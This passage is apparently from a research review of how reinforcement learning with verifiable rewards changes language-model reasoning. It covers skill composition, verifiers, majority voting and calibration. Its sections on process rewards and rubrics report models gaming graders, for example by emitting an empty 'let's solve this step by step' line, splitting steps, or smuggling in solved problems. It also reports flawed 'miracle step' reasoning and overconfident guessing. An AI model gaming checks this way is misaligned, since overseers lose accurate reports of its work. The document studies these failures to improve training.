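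This is strong evidence that reward training builds better on separate skills than on memorized combinations, but weaker evidence that it can teach a model to combine skills when the model has no prior ability to do so. The model had already practiced chaining facts, because the questions for each separate skill involved chains of two to five. Although it had not practiced switching between memory and the prompt, it could already answer at least 24% of the combined questions before reward training.

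The model's remaining errors suggest that it learned to switch. On questions it got wrong both before and after reward training, its first mistake before that training came 18.5% of the way through the solution on average, usually in reading the prompt. After the training, it came 71.8% of the way through, usually in recalling a fact.

### Practicing parts or wholes

If a model needs some success at combining skills, a developer still has to decide whether to apply reward training to separate skills or to whole tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Its tasks involve data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a computer. A task for a separate skill might be to insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] at a given position. A whole task might be to insert 4, delete the first number,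 then insert 5, and report the final list.

Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on composed tasks improved its results on both composed tasks and separate skills. The same number of training steps on separate skills often improved those skills but helped little with composed tasks, and hardly at all when the model had to alternate between inserting and deleting. Two models from other families showed the same pattern.

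A composed task contains several operations, so the second group, which trained on composed tasks, got more practice in the same number of training steps. This extra practice cannot explain the whole difference. In the hardest tasks, where the model had to work out several branches and merge their results, all the models were already close to perfect on the separate skills, yet training on those skills still left accuracy on long composed tasks near zero.

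Error rates carry over differently from separate operations to composed tasks than from composed tasks to separate operations. If a model makes mistakes on 1% of separate operations, and the operations in a 20-step task resemble those it practiced, then under He and colleagues' theory it fails the task at most 20% of the time. This limit doesn't hold if the composed task also presents situations that separate practice never covers, such as two operations that are both ready to run. In the other direction, if a mistake in the first step always ruins the final answer, a model that fails 5% of composed tasks gets at most 5% of first steps wrong.

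Wang, Li and colleagues' models did transfer what they learned from single operations to longer problems, so practicing the parts has some use. It should help most when a model can already put the steps together and its mistakes are mainly within individual steps. When the model reads the list correctly after each operation but loses track of which operation comes next, more practice on single operations can fix little.

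Training on combined problems also works with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second, then tested models on chains of three.

| Model size | Accuracy after reward training on separate problems | After reward training that included pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
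| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These models could already solve many chained problems without practice combining skills, so the gains reflect better use of an existing ability more than a new one.

### Which combinations come first

Two problems with the same number of steps can differ greatly in difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, using a version of Countdown with all four arithmetic operations. They trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers and sorted the solutions by shape.

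The models learned balanced shapes first, such as (1 + 2) × (3 + 5) = 24, which splits into two equal parts. Shapes with the longer part last were harder to learn. In 6 / (1 − 3/4) = 24, for example, a model must write "6 /" before it writes the three-number expression that makes the division useful. For solutions whose last operation was division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time with a balanced shape, 77% when the longer part came first and 61% when it came last. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%, so the disadvantage of having to plan ahead had mostly disappeared. With subtraction, that model did slightly better when the longer part came last.

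Through reward training, the smallest model also learned to use the shape A/B + C and its four-number extensions correctly, even though the researchers had removed every puzzle built on them from the training set. Before training, the model could write such expressions but very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. Training therefore seems to have taught the model when to use a shape it could already produce, a result that defenders of either view could cite as support.

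Park and colleagues found a similar tendency in mathematical proofs written in Lean by the model Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. They looked at steps that split a proof into two parts. The longer part came second in 35% of the proofs in the model's fine-tuning data, but in 29% of the proofs the model wrote for the same problems after reward training. The researchers had no copy of the model from just before reward training, so fine-tuning may account for some of the change.

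### Problems that need a new strategy

The least encouraging results come from *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems that tests generalization. After reward training on two separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each but usually failed on problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failures to the training, which never rewarded combining skills. Results from He and colleagues support that explanation.

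It does not fully explain why Sun and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *OMEGA*, found good transfer to combinations in their simulations of bouncing objects. Their training problems also had one feature at a time. They suggest that code makes combining easier. If so, the difference may be that a mathematics problem can require a new step to connect the two skills, which a model that knows both still has to find.

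*OMEGA* also includes problems that require a different strategy because familiar methods cannot solve them efficiently. Reward training raised scores on problems like those in training, but accuracy on the problems requiring a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Familiar methods earned rewards on the training problems, so training did not push the models to look for others. Barzilai and colleagues' theory does not show how to overcome this limitation, because it assumes that the model can already carry out every operation the solution needs.

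## Whether the reasoning improves or only the answers

Most reward training checks only the final answer, so a flawed argument that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same reward as a sound one. Rewarding answers can still improve the reasoning, because sound reasoning usually leads to the right answer more often.

Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason soundly. Sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones 20% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 27 are sound and right, and 14 are unsound and right. If the model learns to imitate only these 41 attempts, selected by their final answers without checking any steps, the sound share rises to 27/41, or 66%. A second round raises it to 90%, because each round multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by 0.90/0.20 = 4.5.

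If unsound attempts also succeed 90% of the time, that ratio is 1 and the sound share stays at 30% however long training lasts. If they succeed 95% of the time, the sound share falls to 20% after ten rounds, while accuracy rises from 93.5% to 94%.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved a similar result for GRPO. Let p be the share of sound attempts, α the chance that a sound attempt is right, β the chance that an unsound one is right, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In large groups, the average advantages are

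sound attempts: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound attempts: −p(α − β)/σ

In the example, these are +1.0 and −0.43, so the update favors sound reasoning on average. But an unsound attempt that reaches the right answer by chance still receives +1.2, the same as any other attempt with the right answer.

The theorem assumes that α is greater than β, but training can make this false. Suppose 10 of the 70 unsound attempts use a shortcut that always works, such as recalling the answer, and the other 60 are guesses that are right one time in 15. Unsound attempts are still right 20% of the time overall, and the first round again raises the sound share to 66%. But that round removes most of the guesses and keeps all the shortcuts, so the remaining unsound attempts are right 73% of the time. The second round raises the sound share only to 70%, and every later round lowers it.

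### Right answers from broken arguments

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of flawed solution that still reached the right answer, all from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had been rewarded only for correct answers. In some, the model tested a few cases and declared a general rule. In others, it assumed without proof that a triangle was equilateral, which happened to be the case that mattered. "Miracle steps" are places where a derivation breaks down and the correct result then appears without justification.

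To see whether the model could be recalling these results, the researchers had it answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer 83% of the time for problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. This fits memorization, but the researchers note that it is only a correlation.

### Counting only sound solutions

If starting models often reach right answers by bad reasoning, pass@k overstates their reasoning ability. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It is calculated like pass@k, except that an attempt counts only if the answer is right and a grader approves the reasoning. Their grader was another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which judged each solution three times. The researchers reported separate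 results for requiring at least one approval, a majority, and all three, and they checked some verdicts by hand.

Researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its reward-trained version. On ordinary pass@k, which checks only whether at least one of k attempts reaches the right answer, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. In one solution that the grader faulted, the starting model mistook a rhombus for a square and wrongly placed its center on a curve, but still got the correct answer, 480.

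The advantage was small on MATH500 and absent on Minerva. It also disappeared at large k on the AIME when the starting model had already learned long reasoning from another model's solutions.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) counted how many of 50 hard problems had at least one approved solution in 192 attempts.

| Model | Thinking mode off | Thinking mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% |
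| After 100 steps of reward training | 52% | 60% |

With thinking off, reward training seems to have created a great deal of sound reasoning, but the starting model could produce nearly as much with thinking on. The reward-trained model's remaining lead of 60% to 50% amounts to five problems, and another reward-trained version reached only 46%.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training recipe and tracked the model's reasoning as it trained. The share of correct answers whose reasoning the grader approved began to rise early. After about 400 steps, the model answered most training problems correctly almost every time, but on the median problem the grader still rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers. Rewarding only the answers could do little more to fix this reasoning, because a group of attempts that are all correct produces no update.

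Another of their experiments relies less on the grader. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the starting model on solutions from different stages of reward training, and later solutions generally produced better models. A copy trained on solutions from the finished model nearly matched that model's pass@1. Even solutions that the grader had rejected became more useful for fine-tuning as reward training went on. This shows that the solutions became better training data, but not necessarily that their reasoning became more valid.

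### How far to trust the grader

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested graders by deliberately damaging solutions. They took 720 correct solutions and made four altered copies of each. Three graders, including the one Wen and colleagues used, then judged every version.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' grader |
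|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% approved | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference. The two larger graders reacted strongly to a wrong final answer, but less strongly when the wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning. They seem to have mainly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

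A grader could reasonably dismiss one out-of-place number in a long solution as a slip, and the researchers did not check by hand whether later steps used that number. Still, CoT-Pass@K depends on the grader noticing bad steps when the answer is right, and these graders missed the bad steps in the test.

Allowing many attempts makes it more likely that the grader will approve flawed reasoning at least once. If a grader wrongly approves 5% of flawed solutions, a model that reaches the right answer by luck 100 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one approval. Having the grader vote three times on each solution helps if its mistakes are random, but not if it makes the same mistake each time.

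But the graders did not approve everything. Qwen3.6 approved 62% of right answers from the older Qwen2.5 models and 95% of those from newer models. The lower rate may reflect glaring errors, like the rhombus, or untidy writing. The gap Wen and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that reward training made solutions look sounder, and their hand checks suggest that some of the improvement was real. The measure is less informative for newer models. At 64 attempts, requiring approval lowered their scores by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 19.7 for the older generation.

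### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Even a valid argument may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short. After the first k of its T tokens, they forced the model to answer and recorded p_k, the probability of the answer it had originally given. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

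CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that has settled on its answer before writing anything scores close to zero.

Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests what a reader can get from the text. The researchers removed the stated answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o mini gave the same answer both times. This is a lenient test, since the two answers can match even if the reasoning leaves out steps or the answer is wrong.

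The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. Two measures, CIR and SR, fell on 19 and 17 of the puzzles respectively. They rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

They then trained copies of the model to answer immediately. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies did about as well as the ones that wrote out reasoning, scoring 5 points higher on average. On puzzles where at least one measure was high, the copies that wrote out reasoning were ahead by 18 points. So the model had learned to solve some puzzles without writing out the reasoning, and on those the text before the answer contributed little.

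Correct reasoning can have a low CIR. A model that finds the answer halfway through its reasoning and spends the rest checking it will score lower than one that stops as soon as it finds the answer, although both needed the reasoning to reach it. The puzzles were also simple enough for a small model to learn to answer directly, which is much less likely for a problem that takes pages of algebra.

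Two fairly simple changes to training corrected the problem. The first, tested on eight puzzles with scores near zero, was to fine-tune the model on 64 explanations written by a stronger model before reward training. SR after reward training was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without the explanations, and accuracy was also higher. The second was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which improved both measures without lowering accuracy. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained under a stricter version of SR that removed such copies.

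### Why useless steps can survive

According to the argument about "vestigial reasoning", reward training often puts no pressure on a model to drop reasoning that does nothing. GRPO strengthens every token in a successful attempt, so it reinforces phrases that occur more often in successful attempts, whether or not they cause the success.

A model learning to rotate a grid of numbers may at first need to write out intermediate grids. Attempts that include them succeed more often, so training makes writing them out more common. Later, the model may learn to produce the rotated grid in one step. Attempts with careless or missing intermediate grids are then correct just as often, so the reward no longer favors careful attempts over the others. Once every attempt succeeds, updates stop and the model keeps its remaining habits, even if they no longer help.

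A tight token budget discourages rambling by cutting off long responses, which may be why Shan Yang's model learned to hesitate less. A direct penalty on length would discourage rambling more strongly, but it could also train the model to compress its reasoning until people can no longer follow it.

### Scoring each step

If rewarding only answers leaves flaws in the reasoning, the obvious remedy is to reward the reasoning as well. How much this helps depends on how well the grader separates sound reasoning from unsound. In the opening example, suppose a right answer is rewarded only if a grader also approves the reasoning behind it, and the grader approves 90% of the sound attempts and 50% of the unsound ones. The first round then raises the sound share to 78% instead of 66%. If the grader approved both kinds at the same rate, the share would still be 66%.

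One approach is to train a separate model, called a process reward model, to score each step. This can show where a solution went wrong and give credit for a good start. But the scores are predictions, and the model being trained can learn to exploit their errors.

In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, using only a scoring model's ratings of its solutions as the reward. With a scorer called Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. When they reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. This means that much of what the model had learned was a style that the scorer rated highly.

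With a scorer from Qwen that looks for the first mistake, the reward reached its maximum within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistake. Both runs are extreme cases, because the model was too weak for the problems and nothing checked its answers.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes other tricks. When the reward included the average score per step, models broke simple operations into many trivial steps. When the reward was divided by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into one step. Some also added an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the scorer graded that problem instead. Yet a version of the training with format rules against such additions did better on competition mathematics than training on correct answers, so step scores can work if developers prevent these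 tricks.

Keeping the answer check closes some loopholes, since an empty sentence then earns nothing. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026) sets out to combine the answer check with a reward for reasoning. Another option is to compare individual claims in the reasoning with known facts, as *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) does. A smooth style doesn't help a false claim pass this comparison, but the method works only where someone already knows whether the claims are true.

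### Grading against a rubric

Mang and colleagues wanted to check for the particular ways a solution can go wrong. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric of requirements, such as confirming that a quantity is not zero before dividing by it. They then trained a small model to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric. It detected flawed solutions better than the alternatives they tried. Its F1 score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms and is 1 when perfect, was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a general grader without a rubric and 0.38 for a step scorer.

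They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on this score and another on correct answers only. The table shows the share of 2024 AIME problems solved within 1,024 attempts, and the number of three kinds of flawed solution across the tests.

| | Reward for the answer | Reward from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, counting any right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Solved, counting only approved reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |
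| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Operations without checking their conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The last row rose probably because the model wrote more detailed solutions, which gave it more chances to slip.

Gemini wrote the rubrics and also judged the reasoning in the final test, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce reasoning that Gemini approves. A comparison with human judgments found no such bias. The score in the first row does not depend on Gemini's judgment and also rose a lot, though more varied guesses could explain some of the rise, given that many attempts at AIME problems.

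*PRIME* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it reports accuracy at the task itself, and it shows that checking the reasoning can improve answers too. Adding a requirement that the reasoning be consistent with the answer, as judged by a larger model, raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

A rubric catches only the faults it lists. In a medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong graders using the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. When similar graders judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the starting model's response on 78.4%. The model had learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of overall quality. Graders can also make mistakes of their own. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed in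 *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that models learn to exploit biases deliberately planted in a grader. In mathematics, 17.6% of the solutions that received a perfect 10 from Mang and colleagues' scorer were flawed.

### Proofs that the model checks itself

A proof may have no final answer to check, so the reward has to be based on the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began by training a verifier to score proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound apart from minor errors, and 0 if fatally flawed. Mathematicians supplied the correct scores for the first round.

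The verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that did not exist, so the researchers trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real. Including the meta-verifier's verdict in the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. However, the meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so some of it could come from the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

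The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

where the second part also depends on whether the faults it reports are real. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the flaws and describes them correctly, and nothing if the model calls the proof complete. With minor errors, honesty earns 0.62 and a false claim of completeness at most 0.50. A complete proof that the model recognizes as complete earns 1, so the best strategy is to find and repair the faults before finishing.

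Human experts marked the results, so the scores do not depend on the verifier that had supplied the reward. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. It reached these scores through an extensive search that started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Rewarding proofs can therefore produce rigorous mathematics, but without a version trained only on answers for comparison, it is unclear how much the new reward contributed.

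A model could still exploit this system with a subtle error that the verifier consistently misses, even if the check is repeated 64 times. The developers retrained the verifier on new proofs as the writer improved, which makes any one weakness harder to exploit for long. In the last two rounds, however, the training labels came from the models instead of mathematicians.

### Proofs that a computer checks

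Proof assistants such as Lean remove most of this uncertainty because they accept a proof only if every step follows. In the opening example, every rewarded attempt would then be sound from the first round. The method works even on difficult problems. Shao, Luo and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025.

Formal proof requires someone to translate the problem into a formal language, and if the translation is wrong, even a flawless proof doesn't solve the original problem. Models can mistranslate the problem when they write the statement themselves, as the faulty specifications in AuXSpec showed. An almost complete argument also earns no credit unless the developers add partial rewards.

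A valid proof also does not guarantee that the surrounding text is sound. In *VeriLogic* (2026), a model reasons in words about whether a statement is true and also submits a formal proof. It earns separate rewards for the right verdict, for a valid proof, and for agreement among the verdict, the proof, and its final answer. If it correctly judges a statement true but its proof fails, it keeps only the reward for the verdict. This exposes lucky verdicts without a valid proof, but the program does not check every sentence of the reasoning in words, so mistakes there can go unnoticed.

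## Consistency across attempts and the errors that remain

Someone who asks a model a question usually sees one attempt, but they care whether the model would be right every time they asked. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it is right on all of k independent attempts with probability p^k.

If the selection view is right and training makes the model rely on its most successful patterns, attempts at the same problem should agree more often, and errors from occasionally picking a poor pattern should become rarer. The errors that remain should be repeated across attempts, because a favored pattern that fails on a problem should fail in much the same way each time.

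### Five problems before and after

Suppose a model solves each of five problems 40% of the time. After training, it solves three of them 95% of the time, one 60% of the time and one never. The last column shows what would have happened if training had instead raised the success rate on every problem to the average of those five rates.

| | Before | After | Same average, even gains |
|---|---|---|---|
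| Right on a single attempt | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Right four times out of four | 3% | 51% | 23% |
| Right at least once in four | 87% | 79% | 99% |

Uneven gains make the model more consistent but reduce its coverage. Spreading out the success rates p raises the average of p⁴, the chance that all four attempts succeed, because that curve bends upward, and lowers the average of 1 − (1 − p)⁴, the chance that at least one succeeds, because that curve bends downward. Chen Yang uses the second effect to explain how a trained model can fall behind its starting model at large k even if training helps hard problems on average.

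The fifth problem also makes up a larger share of the wrong attempts after training, rising from 20% to about 65%.

### Equal starts, opposite results

Real models show the same split. The starting model solved each of Chen Yang's two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Luck does not explain the difference, because the results were consistent when Chen Yang divided ProRL's attempts into two halves of 64. One problem had 53 and 52 successes, and the other had none in either half. Across all 1,060 competition problems, 38% ended unusually far from the average for their starting success rate, whereas chance alone would be expected to put 5% that far away.

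Few problems go from some successes to none after training. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed every attempt at 33 problems (3.1%) that the starting model had solved at least once, and the share was 2% to 3% for every pair of models whose curves crossed. Some of these losses are due to chance. Even if training changed nothing, a model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 on a problem would fail all 128 new attempts 37% of the time, and the starting model had typically solved the lost problems only about twice.

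A longer test gives better evidence. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, ProRL never solved 22 problems that its starting model had solved between 1 and 18 times in 256 attempts. Chen Yang raised the total to 4,352 attempts per problem, nearly half of them with no cutoff on unlikely tokens, but ProRL still never solved 13 of the 22.

Chen Yang also shows that leaving out the lost problems makes every crossover disappear. Leaving out a model's losses while keeping its gains is bound to improve its results, so this finding is less informative than it sounds. But leaving out the same number of equally hard problems that the trained model still solved did not remove the crossovers, so the damage does seem to lie in the small group of lost problems.

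### The same wrong answer again and again

More than 99% of DeepScaleR's 4,224 attempts at its 33 lost problems ended normally with a boxed answer, so a lack of tokens does not explain the failures. A second round of marking found no correct answers that the checker had missed.

Many of the attempts gave the same wrong answer. On the median lost problem, a single wrong answer made up 51% of DeepScaleR's attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that it still sometimes solved. On ProRL's 22 problems, that share averaged 88%. The starting model's most common answer was already wrong on 29 of the lost problems, and DeepScaleR settled on that same answer in 14 of them.

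One of these problems takes a cube with sides of length 1 and removes every point within a distance of 3/5 of a corner, with distance measured parallel to the edges. The regions removed at neighboring corners overlap slightly, because 3/5 + 3/5 is more than 1, and the correct answer is 179/250. Ignoring the overlap and subtracting 9/250 for each of the eight corners gives 89/125. The starting model found the correct answer once in 128 attempts, while DeepScaleR answered 89/125 in 125 of its 128. In one attempt, DeepScaleR identified a point that lay in two regions, then wrote "Wait, perhaps another way" and returned to the conclusion that the regions don't overlap.

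Chen Yang tested how early ProRL goes wrong by giving it the opening tokens of the starting model's correct solutions to nine of the lost problems. ProRL continued from openings of different lengths, 32 times for each length.

| Correct opening supplied | Continuations that reached the right answer |
|---|---|
| 8, 32 or 128 tokens | 0% |
| 512 tokens | 0.7% |
| 2,048 tokens | 2.3% |
| 4,096 tokens | 17.2% |

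The median solution ran to about 5,800 tokens, so the longest opening covered roughly 70% of it. Even the 17.2% comes largely from one problem, which ProRL then solved in all 32 continuations. It did not solve five of the eight problems with solutions this long in any continuation. Part of the difficulty may lie in the last steps, so it would help to know how often the starting model finishes from the same openings. Still, a bad first step cannot fully explain the errors if ProRL so often returns to the wrong answer after thousands of correct tokens.

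### How training can strengthen a mistake

The ideal formula for reward training never lowers a success rate, so it cannot explain these losses. Chen Yang uses a version with an added exponent:

P*(y) ∝ P₀(y)^α · e^(r(y)/β)

When α = 1, this is the earlier formula. When α is above 1, it also sharpens the distribution, as power sampling does, making common responses more common whether they are right or wrong.

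Suppose the starting model gets each of two problems right 11% of the time. On the first, its errors are spread over 89 different answers, each with a probability of 1%. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer in the other 89% of attempts. If α = 2, β = 1 and each answer is treated as a single response, the success rate rises to 79% on the first problem and falls to 4% on the second, even though the reward multiplies the correct answer's weight by the same factor in both cases.

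Some sharpening of this kind is plausible, because GRPO's cap on the size of updates may favor common choices even when rewards are random. DeepScaleR had not trained on any of its 33 lost problems, so it must have carried over habits it learned elsewhere. ProRL may have trained on some of its 22 lost problems, because half the problems in that test came from DeepScaleR's public training set.

One question used to test Chen Yang's own training runs asked what Chebyshev's inequality guarantees, which is a bound that holds for any distribution. The starting model gave the right bound once in 256 attempts, and its most common mistake was to assume a bell curve. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the model was right 39 times in 256. None of the four GRPO versions was ever right, and more than 80% of their answers assumed the bell curve. That assumption suits many probability problems, so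 reward on those problems may well have strengthened it.

The runs also confirm that attempts at the same problem agree more after training. The most common answer made up 51% of the starting model's attempts on average, 69% after fine-tuning and 83% to 85% after GRPO.

### What a vote can repair

A simple remedy for unreliable answers is to sample many and return the most common one. Like a low temperature, this helps when errors are scattered but fails when the most common answer is wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that such a vote settles on the model's most common answer as the number of attempts grows, so when that answer is wrong, enough attempts make the vote almost certain to fail.

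If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and scattered answers otherwise, voting makes it less accurate. The most common answer is right about 11% of the time with 100 attempts and less than 0.01% of the time with 1,000. Those 1,000 attempts will almost certainly include about 300 correct ones, but picking them out requires a way to check answers.

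The errors a model still makes after a large vote are systematic, and the rest are random. Bay and Yearick's figures for three of Meta's Llama models show how large each part can be, although they don't compare the models before and after training that rewards correct reasoning.

| Model and test | Single attempt | Large vote | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% |
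| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH500 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

The smallest model is wrong on 73% of single attempts. Choosing its most common answer by vote lowers the error rate to 55%, and almost all of the improvement comes within 64 attempts. The model gets only 20% of the problems right more than half the time, so most of the vote's successes depend on the wrong attempts giving different answers. Training that made the wrong attempts agree on one answer would remove this advantage.

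In the example with five problems, if the wrong answers were scattered, a vote over many attempts would get all five right before training and four after. Training can therefore improve single attempts while making voting worse.

### Voting before and after training

In practice, voting often improves too. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared votes over 256 attempts before and after reward training for the 1.5 and 3 billion parameter Qwen2.5 models. Voting accuracy rose on both training and test problems, even though the models' pass@k curves converged with those of their starting models. The right answer must have become the most common one on some problems where it wasn't before, so training corrected some systematic errors.

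*Steepest Paths First* shows which problems accounted for the gains and how much the gains depend on the reward. The researchers sorted 512 test problems by how the starting model did on them in 32 attempts, then compared ordinary reward training with training that rewarded the most common answer in each group, right or wrong. The table gives the change in single-attempt accuracy, in percentage points, and leaves out 29 problems that the starting model always solved.

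| Training | Most common answer was right (280 problems) | Most common answer was wrong (121) | Never right (82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rewarded, 40 steps | +28.2 | +42.1 | +13.2 |
| Common answers rewarded, 40 steps | +24.0 | +25.5 | +6.3 |
| Common answers rewarded, 100 steps | +22.3 | +18.8 | +2.1 |

Rewarding correct answers helped most on problems where the starting model's most common answer was wrong. On those problems, that wrong answer fell from 28% of attempts to 11%. Training therefore rarely makes a mistake permanent, which agrees with Chen Yang's figure of 2% to 3%.

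Rewarding common answers also reduced the old mistake to 22% at first, but it was back at 30% by step 100. Coverage rose and then fell below the starting model's. After 20 steps, the model solved 34 problems that the starting model had missed in 32 attempts, and missed 9 that the starting model had solved. After 100 steps, it had gained 9 and lost 34.

Rewarding the most common answer surprisingly helps even on problems where that answer is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the way each training step combines updates from many problems. They estimate that a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. Correct labels push the model in a shared direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to the number of problems, while mistaken labels push in unrelated directions and their combined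 effect grows only with the square root of that number. As a result, the correct labels dominate in a batch of 256 problems.

Their measurements support this. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, and they estimate that the combined update still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of them. During training, the majority answer on problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right about three times as often as it would from resampling alone. Rewarding correct answers still led to better voting accuracy in the end.

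The cancellation fails when many problems share the same kind of error. In another test, reversing up to 30% of the labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same fraction by a rule, so that the longest correct and the shortest wrong responses got the wrong label, ruined the direction. The same arithmetic may explain the lost problems. A batch pushes the model toward whatever works on most problems, so a problem where the usual method fails has almost no influence on how the model learns to answer it.

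Wilson and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which rewarding common answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500, using votes over 64 attempts, from 66.4% to 85.2%. This gain probably overstates how many systematic errors training repaired, because with a better test setup the starting model can score close to 66.4% on a single attempt.

Training produces similar changes on image questions. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), the reward came from a judge model instead of an answer key. On two counting tests, training made a correct minority answer the most common one on 7% and 5% of questions. Using the judge to choose among the original answers had failed on these questions. On a test of reading text in images, the trained model got about 15% of questions right after the starting model had failed all 32 attempts.

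### Why the reward favors guessing

When attempts agree on a wrong answer, comparing them is no longer a good way to detect the mistake. A user who asked ProRL about one of its 22 lost problems several times would see the same wrong answer in nearly nine attempts out of ten. The model could still help by expressing doubt, but the usual reward does not reinforce this.

A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If eight attempts under GRPO include one correct guess, four wrong guesses and three admissions of ignorance, the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each. The five guesses average +0.23, so training makes guessing more likely and admitting ignorance less likely.

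The reward also doesn't depend on how sure the model sounds, so it penalizes a confident error no more than a hesitant one (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, 2026). A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked calibration while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied much less between answers. A separate measure of overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362, which suggests that accuracy did not keep pace with confidence.

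One remedy is to subtract a penalty c for each wrong answer and give 0 for abstaining. Answering with confidence p then has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%. The developer has to choose this threshold in advance, although a doctor and a quiz player would want different thresholds.

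### Rewards that score confidence

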